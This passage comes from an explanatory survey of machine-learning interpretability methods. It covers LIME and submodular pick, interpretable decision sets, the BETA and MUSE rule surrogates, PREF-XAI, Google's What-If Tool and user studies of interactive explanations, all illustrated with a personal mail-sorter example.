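Message B comes first because its features have a total importance of 1.4, compared with 1.3 for A and 0.6 for C. Message A would then add only "invoice", which has an importance of 0.4, because the user has already seen the effect of a known sender in B. Message C adds 0.6, so it comes second. Finding the best possible set is slow when there are many messages, but choosing the message that adds the most at each step always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

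Groce and colleagues' methods choose test cases where the output is probably wrong, whereas submodular pick chooses cases that show a variety of reasons for the outputs, whether the outputs are right or wrong. Submodular pick would probably be more useful to a user who wants to know what the sorter generally bases its outputs on.

However, submodular pick treats a feature as covered after a single example. If "invoice" raises one message's score and lowers another's, the second message adds nothing to the coverage, so the user could easily miss that the sorter treats strangers differently. The procedure also chooses only from the messages it has, which cannot show how the sorter would handle mail from a new job. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to extend the procedure to images or tables. Most words are missing from most messages, so it is easy to see which words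 an explanation covers. A table has a value in every column, so coverage can't be judged this way.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" to test whether explanations help people judge a whole model. They trained a second classifier on the same posts after removing many of the misleading features, such as email headers. To see how the two classifiers would perform outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism.

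| | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test score would pick the original classifier, which did only slightly better than guessing on the web pages. The researchers recruited online workers who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations for six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that they chose correctly 89% of the time. In the paper, workers did much better when submodular pick had selected the documents than when the selection was random. They also did better with LIME than with the method that deletes influential words until the prediction changes.

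Every worker saw some kind of explanation, so the study didn't directly compare people with and without explanations. But according to Ribeiro, the two classifiers usually made the same predictions for different reasons, so workers without explanations would have had little basis for telling them apart. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that participants in Groce and colleagues' study didn't notice the problems in the newsgroup data, even after looking at many mistakes.

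The task was easier than judging a mail sorter in that workers knew they had two classifiers to compare and could pick whichever relied on more sensible words. They didn't have to decide whether the better one was good enough to use, and it was still wrong on nearly a third of the web pages. The user of a personal model usually has only one version and must decide how far to trust it. But she has the advantage of knowing her own reasons for reading a message, and Ribeiro expects explanations to help most where people already have good intuitions.

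### Deleting misleading words

In another experiment, online workers improved the original classifier by deleting words from its explanations. Ten people each looked at ten documents, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, producing a different version for each person. Five new people then worked on each of the ten versions, producing 50, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers knew about the web pages the researchers would use to test the results.

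Average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 72%, higher than the 69% Ribeiro had achieved by cleaning the data himself. Some of the misleading features were easy to recognise. The name "Keith", for instance, occurred in 12% of the atheism posts and none of the Christianity posts, because a man called Keith often wrote to the atheism newsgroup. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could repair a classifier in just under 11 minutes.

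Submodular pick helped here too. People deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds when it chose the documents, compared with 157 when the choice was random, and their classifiers became more accurate. They also largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200, and all of them chose 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that people were converging on similar, correct models.

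When a participant in the experiment deleted the wrong words, later participants often corrected the mistake, because they shared roughly the same idea of what Christianity and atheism are about. A personal model, such as one that sorts one person's mail, would benefit less from this kind of agreement, because nobody else could correct that person's mistakes in this way.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

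In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier made its two mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked them whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Participants then saw the same photographs with LIME highlighting the parts that had influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions.

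| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The husky experiment succeeded because the explanations lowered participants' trust in a model that did not deserve it. Measuring success by an increase in trust would have made this result a failure. In the other two experiments, explanations also helped by showing people which features or which classifier they should not trust. The husky test also shows how a good record can mislead, since more than a third of the participants, all of whom knew about machine learning, were reassured by eight correct predictions out of ten.

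The experiment had no control group, so some participants might have reconsidered just because the researchers asked the same questions a second time. This seems unlikely to account for the whole change, since the number who mentioned snow more than doubled and participants became much more certain that it was the decisive feature.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no good classifier for comparison. If explanations simply made people more suspicious, they would lower trust in a good classifier as well as a bad one. Ribeiro acknowledged part of this difficulty in the podcast interview, saying that the experiments tested whether people could recognise models that didn't deserve trust, rather than measuring trust itself. He said he didn't know how to measure whether people trust a model that does deserve it, except by having them use it or pay for it. A further experiment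 could randomly assign participants to a good or a bad husky classifier, with or without explanations, and check whether explanations widen the difference in trust between the two.

Explanations can also preserve trust after a mistake. Ribeiro described an image network that classified a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar. The explanation highlighted a part of the instrument that does look like an electric guitar. He said he still trusted the network "because I still see it doing sensible things". His trust may be reasonable for an expert who knows how such networks fail. But a sensible explanation of one mistake is weak evidence about the next prediction, and other experiments have found that explanations can raise trust without good reason.

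### Running time and language models

LIME runs the model once for every altered copy, so its running time depends mainly on the number of copies and the model's speed. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes. A user who asks about one message can tolerate a three-second wait, but submodular pick needs an explanation of every candidate, and at three seconds each, 1,000 messages would take 50 minutes. An assistant would have to prepare the explanations in advance and might have to start again whenever the model changed.

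The copies don't depend on each other, so a computer can process many of them at once, which the random forest test did not do. Hardware that classifies 1,000 images a second, for example, can process 5,000 copies in five seconds. Methods that improve the explanations often need more computation, which offsets some of this speedup. In the sepsis test, S-LIME could use up to 100,000 copies, 100 times as many as LIME used, and *Green LIME* describes an approach to choosing a kernel width that requires several runs.

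Large language models make LIME's running time and expense a problem again. If an assistant takes one second to answer a prompt, running 1,000 altered prompts one after another takes about 17 minutes and costs as much as 1,000 ordinary answers. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) reduces both by querying the assistant's model only once. A smaller, open model then calculates how probable that answer would be after each change to the prompt, and the method fits its explanation to these probabilities. It also uses a sampling strategy that needs fewer altered prompts. *RoPE-LIME* claims a drastic reduction in cost, but the probabilities describe the smaller model, so the explanation is accurate for the assistant only to the extent that the two models respond to changes in the same way.

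LIME is also harder to apply to a language model because the output is a passage of text. A mail sorter produces one score, which a linear model can imitate. For a language model, the designer has to choose a number to represent the text, such as the probability of the original answer or how similar a new answer is to the old one. These choices lead to different explanations. For example, if deleting a sentence from the prompt changes "Tuesday at three" to "Thursday at three", a similarity score based on shared words would stay high, even though the user would miss her meeting.

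Deleting single words or parts of words also works badly for long prompts. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), it corrupts the grammar so severely that the results are noisy and don't reflect coherent reasoning. The paper therefore adapts LIME to remove whole sentences, as a fairer comparison for its own method. Sentence-level explanations are easier to read but less precise. For example, one might show that an assistant's suggestion depended on the second sentence of an email without showing that the word "not" in that sentence made the difference.

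Whole sentences could be suitable units for explaining a personal assistant that stores what it knows about its user as text. Suppose its prompt includes six facts, such as that the user prefers afternoon meetings. Including or leaving out each one gives only 64 combinations, few enough to try them all, so the explanation would no longer depend on a random sample. It could still vary if the assistant gives different answers to the same prompt. A linear fit would still give each fact only one weight, so if two facts mattered only in combination, the explanation would be misleading in the same way as the one for "not bad".

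## Interpretable decision sets, a model written as short rules

A decision set is a classifier made of independent if-then rules in no particular order. The rules make the predictions themselves, whereas a model-agnostic explanation like LIME's approximates a model that already exists. Someone who reads the rules is reading the model, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. A decision set explains another model only when a designer trains it on that model's predictions instead of on the correct labels.

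Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, developed a method for learning rules that are both accurate and easy to read.

### Three rules for a mail sorter

Suppose a sorter has learned three rules from 100 messages, of which 40 were important and 60 could wait.

| Rule | Messages it matches | Matches it labels correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the sender is the school, the message is important | 10 | 9 | 0.36 |
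| If the user usually answers the sender, the message is important | 30 | 27 | 0.77 |
| If the message has an unsubscribe link, it can wait | 50 | 42 | 0.76 |

The user's manager writes to move Thursday's meeting. This message matches only the second rule, and the sorter labels it important for that reason alone.

The school then sends a newsletter that announces a trip and has an unsubscribe link at the bottom. It matches the first and third rules, which disagree, so the sorter needs a tie-breaker. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. The unsubscribe rule scores 0.76 and the school rule 0.36, so the sorter marks the newsletter as one that can wait. The school rule is right more often when it applies (90% against 84%), but F1 also depends on the share of messages with its label that a rule finds, and the school rule found only nine of the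 40 important ones. A tie-breaker that compared only how often each rule is right would have put the newsletter at the top.

A message that matches no rule, such as the first one from a new dentist, gets a default label. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common label in the training data, which here is "can wait". In their experiments, the default or the tie-breaker decided between 14% and 22% of cases. A user who sees only the rules can't tell how these cases were labeled, so the interface should also show the default and the tie-breaker.

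A decision list puts the same kind of rules in order, and the first rule that matches decides. If the unsubscribe rule came first, the list itself would show how the newsletter is classified, without a separate tie-breaker. But the school rule would then mean "if the sender is the school and there is no unsubscribe link", because each rule depends on all the rules above it. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a medical list whose third rule seems to predict diabetes for everyone over 60 with a high body mass index, but applies only to people who match neither the lung cancer rule nor the depression rule above it.

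### How the method chooses its rules

The method first uses a standard algorithm, Apriori, to find combinations of conditions that occur together in at least 1% of the training examples. It pairs each combination with every possible label to produce candidate rules. It then looks for the set of candidates *R* that maximises

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

where each λ is a weight and each *f* rewards one property:

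- *f₁*: few rules
- *f₂*: few conditions in total
- *f₃*: little overlap between rules with the same label
- *f₄*: little overlap between rules with different labels
- *f₅*: at least one rule for every label
- *f₆*: few examples that a rule matches but labels wrongly (precision)
- *f₇*: many examples that at least one rule labels correctly (recall)

Two rules overlap on every training example that matches both. The fifth term protects rare labels, which a short set of rules might otherwise leave out. The researchers tried different weights on 5% of the data and kept those that gave the most accurate model within certain limits, such as no more than 15 rules.

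One hundred candidate rules can form about 10³⁰ sets, too many to try them all. But the objective is submodular, which means that adding a rule never helps a set more than it would help a smaller set contained in it. For example, the school rule correctly identifies nine important messages, but if the rule about senders the user usually answers has already caught five of them, the school rule adds only four. An extra rule can also lower the score, because it makes the set longer and may overlap with other rules, so the search has to remove rules as well as add them. For objectives of this kind, a method called smooth local search finds, in a reasonable time, a set whose expected score is at least about two fifths of the best possible.

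This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the method subtracts each penalty from a large constant to keep every term positive. With 1,000 messages and 100 combinations of conditions, each of the two overlap terms starts at 10 million, while the recall term can't exceed 1,000. If all seven weights were equal, a sorter with no rules would score more than 99.9% of the maximum. Different weights can correct this imbalance, but they are hard to choose. Filip and Kliegr (2019), who reimplemented the method as *PyIDS*, point out that the terms have different scales, so a weight doesn't correspond directly to how long or how overlapping the rules will be. The performance of the rules is better evidence for the method than this guarantee.

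### Accuracy and size

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on records of 86,152 defendants released on bail, 21,713 school students and 150,743 patients with one of six diseases. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a model that perfectly separates the labels.

| | Bail outcomes | Graduation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 69.8 | 75.1 | 61.2 |
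| Bayesian decision list | 67.2 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.9 | 77.1 | 63.9 |
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 71.2 | 77.2 | 64.2 |

The decision set beat the list on all three tasks and came within about three points of the uninterpretable models. Much of the gap on diagnosis seems to come from keeping the rules short. When the researchers removed the two terms that reward brevity, AUC rose from 61.2 to 63.6, but the average rule grew from 3.2 conditions to 6.9.

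On the diagnosis data, the decision set had 12 rules and covered all six diseases. The Bayesian list had 11 rules but none for two rare blood cancers. CN2, an older method that also learns unordered rules, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions each.

The paper counts each rule in a list as including the conditions of every rule above it. It reports an average of 8.5 conditions per rule for the Bayesian list, which makes the decision set look much shorter. If the list's 11 rules were equally long, each would have only about 1.4 conditions on the page. This count is a reasonable measure of what a reader has to keep in mind, but the paper cannot have applied it consistently. It reports an average of 8.6 for another list with 32 rules, but even with one condition per rule, that list would average 16.5.

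*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) found that decision sets compare better with decision lists on size when a model must fit its training data perfectly, but that lists do better when the model can give up some accuracy to be smaller. A personal model would usually make that trade, because people are too inconsistent for a perfect fit to be worth having. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) minimise the total number of conditions, because minimising the number of rules first can leave a few very long rules.

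### Can people read the rules?

Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either the decision set or the Bayesian list from the diagnosis data and answered 12 questions. Ten were true-or-false, about whether certain facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. For example, if a rule predicts lung cancer for smokers over 50 with a respiratory illness, knowing that a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness isn't enough. For the other two, students described the patients with a particular disease in their own words.

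| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

When students described a decision list, they often treated a rule as if it stood alone and forgot that it applies only if no rule above it matches. Most people would read a page of rules this way, and this reading is nearly right for a decision set.

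The tie-breaker makes this slightly inaccurate. Someone who has read the mail sorter's three rules would probably describe important mail as "anything from the school, or from people I usually answer", which is wrong about the newsletter. Under the study's guidelines, markers checked whether a description covered the rules for a disease and respected their logic, but the guidelines didn't mention ties or the default. The scores for the decision set may therefore overstate how well students could predict what it would do.

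The groups also saw models with different rules, produced by different algorithms, so format was not the only difference. A cleaner test would present the same classifier once as a set and once as a list. Even so, a gap between 81% and 17% is too large for these differences to explain easily. The students were used to logical conditions, so other people might find both formats harder. The study measured only understanding, not trust.

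### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of decision sets and measured how well people could work out the sets' predictions by hand. They recruited 900 online workers but excluded more than half, mostly for failing practice questions, which left 367. The rules described either the food that aliens liked or the medicines that suited them, so that participants couldn't answer from what they already knew.

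Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they read the rules and a description of an alien, then chose something the rules would recommend. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right recommendation wrong, or a wrong one right.

| What the researchers varied | Range | Extra time for each addition |
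|---|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts | 1 to 5 | About 6 seconds |
| Lines in the decision set | 2 to 10 | About 1 second |
| Terms in each rule's outcome | 2 to 5 | About 2 seconds |
| Times that relevant conditions reappeared | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

An intermediate concept is a group of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "from the school or the football club". Going from one concept to five slowed people by more than 20 seconds, far more than going from two lines to ten. The evidence about size is also less certain, because the paper reports a significant effect of size in only one of the two settings, and its text and table differ on which one.

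Giving a concept a name and defining it separately made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing its conditions out inside the rule. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. Perhaps participants lost time looking up the definitions. A mail sorter's user would not have to look up "family", so familiar concepts may slow her down much less than the unfamiliar ones in the alien experiment slowed participants. Lage and colleagues recommend testing this.

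Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. Someone glancing at her inbox between meetings might rush and make more mistakes. But people got more counterfactual questions wrong than simulation questions, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. A user who wants to know how her sorter would treat a slightly different message therefore faces the hardest of the three tasks, even when she can see all the rules.

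Because repeated conditions made little difference, Lage and colleagues suggest that designers worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new concepts. But rules can overlap without repeating a condition. The school rule and the unsubscribe rule share none, yet they give different predictions for the newsletter. Even if repetition is harmless to readers, overlap may still produce predictions that they don't expect.

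### Fitting rules to a model that nobody can read

A designer who doesn't want to replace a neural network with 12 rules can still use rules to describe it. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) does this with a method called BETA, which collects the opaque model's predictions for a set of examples and fits rules to those predictions. The rules are a surrogate for the whole model, so their fidelity to it is again a concern.

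BETA's rules have two levels. The outer conditions divide the examples into groups, and the inner rules describe how the model behaves within each group. Suppose the neural mail sorter that gave LIME trouble with the word "invoice" labels a message important if its score is above 0.45. BETA could describe it like this:

- If the user knows the sender: the message is important, with or without "invoice".
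- If the user doesn't know the sender: a message with "invoice" can wait, and one without it is important.

These rules make it obvious that "invoice" counts against a message from a stranger, which LIME's linear explanation hid. But they leave out the scores, so a stranger's message without "invoice", which scores 0.48 and only just counts as important, gets the same label as an invoice from a known sender, which scores 0.90.

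The objective resembles the one for ordinary decision sets, but it rewards agreement with the opaque model instead of accuracy, and it discourages using the same feature in both levels. A user can choose which features define the groups, and BETA then draws the outer conditions only from those. Someone about to change jobs might ask BETA to divide the sorter's behaviour by whether she knows the sender, because most of her mail will soon come from strangers. However, BETA measures agreement on examples it already has, so if strangers have rarely written to her, the rules for their mail will rest on very few messages.

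*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor to BETA called MUSE, which uses essentially the same method. The main test in both papers was a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the records of about 33,000 people. BETA's rules agreed with the network about 85% of the time with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20 to do as well. The MUSE paper reports about 80% agreement at ten conditions. Either figure is good for a global explanation of a neural network, but a rule with ten conditions is three times as long as those the Stanford students read.

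The two papers report the same user study. Thirty-three people each saw one of three kinds of rules fitted to the network and answered five questions about them. Another 11 people answered the same questions using rules grouped to match each question. For a question about a patient who smokes and doesn't exercise, for example, the outer conditions were about smoking and exercise.

| Rules shown | Correct answers | Average time |
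|---|---|---|
| Two-level rules | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Two-level rules matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

Matching the rules to the question halved the time participants needed. This is encouraging for exploration tools, but the researchers chose the features for the participants, so the result shows how much the right view of a model helps once somebody has found it. A user working alone would have to think of the question and find that view herself.

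The researchers marked answers against the rules rather than the network. In one question, participants had to say whether the rules let them be "absolutely sure" that a 65-year-old woman was healthy. Someone could answer correctly and still be wrong about the network, which disagrees with the rules in 15% to 20% of cases. If the question had been about the network, the safe answer would always have been no. To study trust, researchers would need to ask people to predict the network's output, including in cases where the rules predict it incorrectly.

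The researchers also wanted to compare MUSE with LIME, but a few preliminary participants found it almost impossible to answer such questions from LIME's explanations, which don't specify the cases each one covers. They therefore showed 12 people both kinds of explanation and asked which they would rather use for these questions. All 12 chose MUSE. The result is fair for questions about groups of cases, but LIME explains single predictions, which the survey didn't cover.

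### Limits for a model of one person

Rules are only as readable as their features. MUSE requires data whose features already mean something to people, such as age or smoking. A mail sorter can easily record whether the user knows the sender, but not whether a message is about something she promised to do. A language model could label messages this way, and the rules would then be short and natural. But its labels would sometimes be wrong, and the user would have to decide whether to trust them before she could learn anything from the rules.

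The rules can also change whenever the model retrains. *MOSS* (2025) describes stability as a prerequisite for trustworthy interpretation and measures it by changing the training data slightly many times, learning a new set of rules each time, and calculating the share of rules that two sets have in common:

stability = 2 × (rules in both sets) / (rules in the first set + rules in the second set)

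Two sets of ten rules that share seven score 0.7. A personal model is likely to score badly on this measure in its first weeks. If it has 200 messages to learn from, conditions that occur together in only two of them meet the 1% threshold for candidate rules, so one new message could add or remove a rule.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method can produce different rules even from the same data, because its search algorithm, smooth local search, makes random choices. Filip and Kliegr found that repeated runs could give quite different sets. The predictions may change too, because the rules are the model. LIME's explanations also vary between runs, but the model they explain stays the same. Filip and Kliegr's software offers a version of the search without randomness, though new messages can still change the rules. They also report that the method was too slow for some larger datasets, contrary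 to what the original experiments suggested, but it might be fast enough for one person's mail.

Rules make it easier to see how a model has changed. A sorter can show its user which rules it has added or dropped since last week, whereas a list of several hundred changed weights would be hard for her to interpret. If she sees that the school rule is gone, she knows which messages to check.

Short rules can still contain conditions that don't matter. Suppose a mail sorter has one rule that marks messages from the manager as important if they mention a deadline, and another that marks them as important if they don't. When the first rule applies to a message, a reader may think the deadline was part of the reason, even though the sorter marks everything from the manager as important. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that this problem is common in models that people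 regard as readable. In one of their examples, a decision tree tests five features on the way to a prediction, but two of them are enough to guarantee it. To discover this, a reader would have to check all eight combinations of the other three.

They concentrate on trees and lists but argue that decision sets are at least as hard to explain as lists. For a list, even deciding whether any change to the input could alter the prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A computer can easily analyse a list with a handful of rules. But a person who reads the rules and concludes that nothing would have changed the outcome may well be wrong, and software that computes the smallest sufficient reason would help her more than the rules alone.

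Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also note that Lakkaraju and colleagues' objective limits overlap between rules only on the training data. Two rules that never matched the same training message can still both match a new one and disagree about it. As of 2023, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method that could guarantee both that rules never conflict and that every possible case matches a rule. For a personal model, conflicts and gaps are most likely just after the user's life changes, when her mail stops resembling the mail the rules were learned from.

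### Choosing explanations to suit the user

Many different rules can truthfully describe the same prediction, and people differ in which they find useful. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, propose learning these preferences. Their method starts with a large collection of rules that agree with an opaque model on all the training examples they match. For each new prediction, it picks out the rules that apply and asks the user to rank a few of them. It then scores every applicable rule by

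score = (weights of the features it mentions) + w_s × support + w_c × confirmation − w_l × length

Support is the share of all examples that fit both the rule's conditions and its label. Confirmation is how much more common the conditions are among examples with that label than among the rest. Length is the number of conditions divided by the largest number possible. The method sets the weights, which are non-negative and add up to one, so that the scores reproduce the user's ranking.

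Suppose the sorter labels half of all mail important, and two rules explain why a message came first: "the sender is the school", which fits 10% of mail, and "it arrived before nine", which fits 30%. The user's earlier rankings have given a weight of 0.5 to the sender, 0.1 to the time, 0.2 to support and 0.1 each to confirmation and length. If each rule has one condition out of a possible two, the scores are

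- school: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.49
- before nine: 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17

The user sees the school rule first, although the other describes three times as much of her mail.

Usually many sets of weights fit a short ranking equally well. One version of the method chooses the weights that separate the ranked rules most clearly, and another averages 10,000 sets of weights drawn at random from those that fit. Greco and colleagues tested both on two datasets about customers leaving a company and one about credit risk. Each version's top five rules overlapped strongly with the user's real favourites, and often included rules the user had not ranked. Rankings of 7 to 12 rules seemed a good compromise between accuracy and effort.

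However, the users were simulated. Each had random weights and ranked rules by the same formula that the method is meant to recover. Real people may be inconsistent, or may like a rule for reasons that the formula leaves out, such as its wording. Greco and colleagues leave studies with people, including tests of any effect on trust, to future work. Few people would rank seven rules to learn why one message came first, though an assistant could perhaps reuse the weights for later messages.

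The learned weights are also an adaptive personal model, of which explanations the user likes, and they could make the sorter harder to judge. In the example, both rules are faithful to the sorter, but the user will probably approve of the one about the school and might be alarmed to learn that the sorter favours anything that arrives before nine. The people who looked at the husky classifier would presumably have preferred explanations about ears and muzzles, and they lost trust in it because LIME showed them snow. An explainer that learns its user's preferences could hide this kind of fault without ever showing her a false rule. A designer could reduce the risk by always including the rule that covers the most messages, however she ranks it.

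## Tools for asking a model what it would do in other cases

If a mail sorter favours messages that arrive before nine, and its explanations never mention this, its user has no sign that something is missing. An exploration tool lets her find out by changing a message's arrival time and running the sorter again. She chooses what to test, and the tool shows her the model's actual output instead of a summary of its reasons.

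A user learns most if she predicts the model's output before looking at it. A wrong prediction shows her where her understanding of the model is mistaken. If she only reads the output, she can easily think she would have expected it.

### One cycle on the mail sorter

The neural mail sorter described earlier labels a message important if its score is above 0.45. It gave a score of 0.90 to an invoice from someone the user knows, and LIME's explanation gave a weight of 0.44 to the known sender and 0.04 to the word "invoice". The user is about to renovate her kitchen and expects invoices from tradespeople who have never written to her.

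1. She asks what would happen if the same invoice came from a stranger. She predicts a large fall, because the sender had the largest weight. The score drops to 0.40, so the message can wait.
2. She asks what would happen if the stranger's message didn't contain "invoice". The word had a small positive weight, so she predicts a slightly lower score. It rises to 0.48, and the message becomes important.
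3. She changes her mental model to "invoices from strangers go to the bottom", predicts what the sorter will do with a plumber's invoice, and checks.

Two edits showed what LIME's explanation had not, and each took only one run of the sorter. She can also tell immediately that the sorter is wrong, because she would want to see the plumber's invoice. She has a good reason to check strangers' mail herself during the renovation and to keep trusting the sorter with mail from people she knows.

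### Google's What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source program from Google for exploring what a model would do in other cases. It works with any kind of model and needs only a trained model and some sample data.

The main example uses census records to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411, a neural network put the probability at 0.336. Changing the gain to $20,000 raised the probability to 0.991.

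The tool can also find the nearest counterfactual, the most similar case in the data that has a different predicted outcome. Here it was someone slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gain. This was puzzling because a much larger gain had also changed the prediction. A plot of the network's score across the whole range of gains showed that the network treated small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income. A gain of zero, the value for 90% of people, didn't clearly indicate either. Someone who had tried only larger gains would have wrongly concluded that the score always rises with the gain.

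In a separate part of the tool, the user picks one or two features, such as sex and race, and sees how often the model is right for each group and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Someone using a mail sorter could compare work mail with family mail. She could also specify how much worse it is to bury an important message than to promote a trivial one, and the tool would find the best threshold for the score. But the tool needs the correct label for every message in the comparison, and only she can supply those.

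### What its users found

Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool. But users had to bring a trained model and a dataset, so most had some experience with machine learning.

A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 cases into the tool to examine a model already in use. The researcher expected one feature to matter, but its plot was flat in every case they looked at. A bug had been keeping that feature from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed. A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's next health measurement and saw that one version's predictions were almost always higher. The code that prepared its data had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error scores had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data. Both users found a bug because the model behaved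 differently from what they expected, and someone who didn't know whether the feature should matter would not have recognized the flat plot as a problem.

MIT students used the tool to study stops by the Boston police. They trained a model on records of more than 150,000 encounters to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. The students had not planned to look closely at which officer made the stop, but in many cases the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time. They concluded that the officer affected the model's predictions more than age, gender or race did.

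The way the tool measures the distance between two cases may have exaggerated this. For a numeric feature, such as age, it adds the difference between the cases divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, such as the officer, it adds nothing if the cases match, and otherwise adds the probability that two random cases would match. Suppose 500 officers made equal numbers of stops and 90% of the people stopped were men. A different officer adds only 0.002 to the distance, while a different gender adds 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). The tool would usually show a counterfactual with a different officer, even if gender affected the prediction just as much. The officer's identity clearly could change predictions, but how often it appeared in the nearest counterfactual is a poor measure of its importance. The same problem would arise with senders' addresses in a mail sorter.

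The tool's developers chose these success stories. They show that exploration can reveal faults that test scores don't, but not how often users explore a faulty model without finding its faults.

### Does interaction help people understand?

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested this in a controlled experiment. They asked 199 online workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, to work out how an algorithm judged applications to a master's programme. The algorithm, which the researchers had trained on 100 invented applicants, added up weighted attributes, such as test scores, and assigned each applicant to one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

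The study randomly assigned people to one of five groups. Two groups used an interactive version, where they could change an applicant's details and see the new decision, and two used a static version, where they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. In each pair, one group also saw a chart of how the attributes added up to the decision (the white-box version), and the other did not (the black-box version). The fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the attributes.

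Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Some questions hid an attribute's name so people couldn't rely on what they already knew about admissions. The table gives the averages implied by the paper's regression results.

| | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
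| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

People with the interactive versions answered about 1.6 more questions correctly than people with the static ones, and spent about four minutes longer. The white-box chart raised the average number of correct answers by about 0.7. The paper reports larger gains, about two questions for interaction and one for the chart, but its analysis appears to count the control group as part of the static black-box group.

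Interaction may have helped partly because people spent more time on the task. According to the paper, participants also used the interfaces to answer the questions, so some may have entered a profile and read the decision without learning how the algorithm worked. This would matter less for a personal model if its user could open the tool whenever she had a question.

Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the experiment could have missed a change of about half a point. Participants' comments suggest why understanding the algorithm had little effect on trust. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Others thought it would miss exceptional cases, or wanted to argue their case to a person. Knowing how the algorithm weighs test scores doesn't resolve these objections. The hidden attribute names also made some participants suspicious.

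It isn't obvious that trust should have risen, because Cheng and colleagues tested only one algorithm and didn't measure whether participants' trust in it was justified.

### TalkToModel, which answers questions in ordinary language

A tool like Google's helps only people who know which control or chart will answer their question. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets people type their question instead. The team included Lakkaraju, who had worked on decision sets, and Singh, one of LIME's developers.

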